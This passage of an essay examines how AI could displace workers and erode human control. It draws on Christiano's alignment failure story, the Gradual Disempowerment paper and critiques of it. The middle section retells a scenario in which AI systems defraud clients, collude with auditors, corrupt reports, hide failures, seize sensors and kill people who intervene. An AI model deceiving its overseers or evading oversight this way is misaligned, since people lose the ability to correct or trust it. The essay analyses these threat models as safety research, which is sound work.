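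Economists often argue that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her own hours are limited and worth more in court. Leicht thinks this protection will weaken because companies can copy an AI as often as they like. If the lawyer could copy herself for a dollar an hour, she would let a copy do the typing, and the secretary could keep his job only by charging less than a dollar an hour.

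He suspects that about five years will separate the two phases, because some kinds of work are hard to train AI for, physical tasks are difficult for machines, and he expects political opposition to preserve some unnecessary jobs. He admits that five years is a guess, but the order of the phases fits Korinek and Suh's baseline path, where wages rise before they fall.

This order creates a political problem, because people who warn of permanent job losses will appear to have been wrong for years, just when governments need to prepare. Leicht therefore wants them to say from the start that the early effects will look ordinary. He also wants statistical agencies to collect more detailed data, and AI companies to disclose how customers use their models to automate work. Total employment is still growing, and a gap appears only among young workers. One would expect this early in the first phase,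 but the data would look the same if the second phase never came.

### Work that people keep for people

Even if machines could do everything, a society might decide that some jobs should remain human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough such jobs can keep labour scarce and wages rising.

They also calculate how a government could maximize wage growth in the scenario that would otherwise reach full automation in 20 years. The government doesn't need to interfere for the first 14 years, but after that it has to slow automation down. With their numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, nine times the business-as-usual rate. A government that cared only about workers' pay would therefore allow quite fast automation but never let it become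 complete.

Keeping humans in jobs such as teaching would sacrifice little output at first, but eventually almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible. Voters might accept losing 2% of potential output to keep human teachers, but not 90%. If only one country did this, it would also fall far behind the others.

Some of these jobs could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish them. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify making a defendant accept the more biased judge. If robot priests became indistinguishable from human ones, people who wanted a human priest might not know whether they had one. A preference for humans probably protects jobs in live sport better than jobs in accountancy, because people watch athletes partly to see what a human body can do, while few clients care whether a human does their accounts.

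### A story in which people repair every failure

Product testing is supposed to keep a gradual path safe through many small corrections. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano, who expects gradual progress, described how this could fail. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

At the start of the story, AI systems run factories, write software, manage investments and help the military choose weapons. People get richer and can still follow what is happening. As the systems' designs become too complicated to understand, people judge the systems by results, such as whether products sell, investments grow and defenders hold a city in a war game.

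Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine from outside. People respond sensibly by penalising an AI whenever a later investigation uncovers a fraud, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and hundreds of cameras. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that people would later discover.

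Drones then threaten to enable untraceable theft, kidnapping and extortion. New regulations make somebody pay for any damage a drone does, and the cities stay safe. Regulators constantly upgrade the rules, but the rules now rely on automated companies, automated police and bookkeeping that no person understands. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would lose its military power. Most people are healthier, better educated and happier than before, so they have little reason to demand a shutdown.

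Eventually people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors always report that all is well. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone understands. In the end, the AI systems take over the sensors and data centres, stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and feed the sensors and data centres perfect news forever, so no report ever shows a failure.

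Each repair in the story removes failures that people can see, but it also rewards systems for failures that people can't see. Suppose there are 1,000 faults a year and people notice 90% of them, so a regulator receives 900 reports. After some years of repairs, there are only 500 faults a year, but people notice just 10% of them, so the regulator receives 50 reports. Undetected faults have risen from 100 to 450, but a regulator who relied on the reports alone would think the repairs had been very successful, because reports have fallen by 94%.

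People are a long way from depending on machines for evidence of driverless cars' mistakes, because a road worker can see a car drive into a closed lane. Other kinds of AI are closer to that point. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning already works less well on GPT-6 Astra, and companies increasingly use AI to check AI. So the corrections that made California's roads safer don't show that the same method will work where people depend on machines for the evidence.

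Christiano's story differs from his main forecast. In the story, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also said little about how much AI might help researchers solve the alignment problem. He guessed that the world would take between three and thirty years to go from "kind of weird" to radically transformed, and he centred the story on three years, which felt a bit fast to him.

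He thought a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less frightening, mainly because people would have time to solve these problems. This concession supports the case for gradual progress, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord count even three years as slow. Gradual progress may not be enough if it still moves faster than people can learn to understand the machines.

### How institutions could stop serving people

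In Christiano's story, AI systems eventually seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever rebelled. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work and cooperation. No one has yet observed how such institutions behave when they no longer need people.

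Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, that money will stop going to workers unless governments redistribute it. People might still live well for a time, while a growing share of production went to data centres and factories that served other machines. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable for them even in a rich economy.

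A state similarly depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a tenth of that activity stops because of strikes or emigration, the government loses $8. If AI companies provide $90 of every $100 and people provide only $10, the same disruption costs it $1. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded this way to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check, because human ones can refuse to fire on a crowd.

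Attempts to fix one institution can weaken another. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, it solves an economic problem but makes citizens dependent on it. They can no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to withhold their work or much of their tax, and it can threaten to cut off their income. This is a serious problem for the income support that looks most useful to workers in a fast takeoff.

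Culture could also drift. In the past, ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out along with the communities that held them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even without human followers.

Companies and politicians would bring all this about by pursuing ordinary advantages. A firm that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers may fear losing a war. The claim that people will have chosen full automation is the weakest of the three, because nobody has chosen the overall result even though each decision along the way is voluntary.

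Gradual loss of control is hard for incident-based rules to catch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that it doesn't come from one actor causing one decisive event, and that much of managing it therefore has to happen after AI has entered society. Illinois requires a developer to report a dangerous incident within 72 hours, but a population can lose its bargaining power gradually, without any single incident to report.

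Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and improving democratic procedures. They concede that limits on AI will mostly delay the process, because the more a limit holds companies and countries back, the more they gain by evading it. They don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

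Their argument explains how people could lose influence, but it doesn't establish how likely this is. People without jobs already have some influence. Retired people vote, own property and often defend their pensions successfully. But workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw their own later, so this example is weak evidence about a society in which almost nobody works. Oil states are also an imperfect comparison, because they differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue.

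### Whether people would resist

People may not lose their influence as quietly as this account suggests. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise, which can slow, redirect or reverse the adoption of a technology.

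He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He imagines a political conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced. Countries would also respond differently, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, for example, has stronger worker protection than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

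Jedlička calls his alternative a social singularity, a sudden social change that happens because people expect transformative AI, possibly before it exists. A prediction that everybody will lose control could frighten people into preventing that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that even if people noticed and tried to coordinate, companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they spread. Jedlička thinks they discuss the possibility of revolt only in passing, which is fair. But his own examples somewhat support their argument, since he describes the direct impact of the machine-breaking as often short-lived. He also accepts that governments could suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a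 long time before any revolt.

His critique of the idea of a smooth decline is convincing, and events in 2026 support it. The Teamsters sued over driverless trucks, and regulators barred Waymo from freeways. The critique is less convincing about how the conflict would end. Dockworkers won limits on automation because ports still needed their labor. If automation removes that kind of power, people who resist early have a much better chance than people who wait until the losses are obvious. But in Leicht's account, most people will see little reason to resist early on.

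### What would have to stay in human hands

For a gradual path to stay reversible, people need evidence that doesn't come from the systems they are judging. Inspecting a random sample can be enough. If one factory in a hundred were secretly making weapons, inspectors who visited 300 factories chosen at random would have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of them. But the visits would be useless if the inspectors couldn't recognize a weapon. A government would therefore have to keep training people to understand the machines, and stop companies from installing machines in critical places if no independent expert could explain what they do.

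People also need to be able to manage without a system after switching it off. Suppose 10,000 engineers can run a country's power grid without AI, 5,000 are enough in an emergency, and 4% of those remaining retire each year without being replaced. After 17 years, fewer than 5,000 remain. The government may still have the legal power to switch the AI off, but doing so would cause blackouts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this loss of skills can start early, because students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. To preserve such skills, hospitals, water companies and armies would have to keep paying people to practise work that machines normally do better.

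The jobs that matter most for control may differ from those that would do most for wages. Ten million human waiters would keep labour scarce but couldn't stop a government from ignoring its citizens. Soldiers, police, judges, legislators and senior officials could, if they had the time and knowledge to refuse an AI's recommendations. A judge who signs every ruling an AI drafts has no control, even if the job is reserved for humans.

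Citizens would need an income that the government couldn't easily withdraw, for example one protected by a constitution and courts with human judges. Owning shares in AI companies would help, though perhaps not for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost influence to industrialists.

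One country can arrange most of this by itself, but it would still fall behind if it stopped while its rivals continued. In Christiano's story, people see the danger while they can still shut the machines down, but they carry on because they fear falling behind China. A workable way to stop would therefore need an agreement between the leading countries, with inspections that each side's own experts could understand. The countries would have to reach it before their armies depended on systems that neither side could safely switch off.
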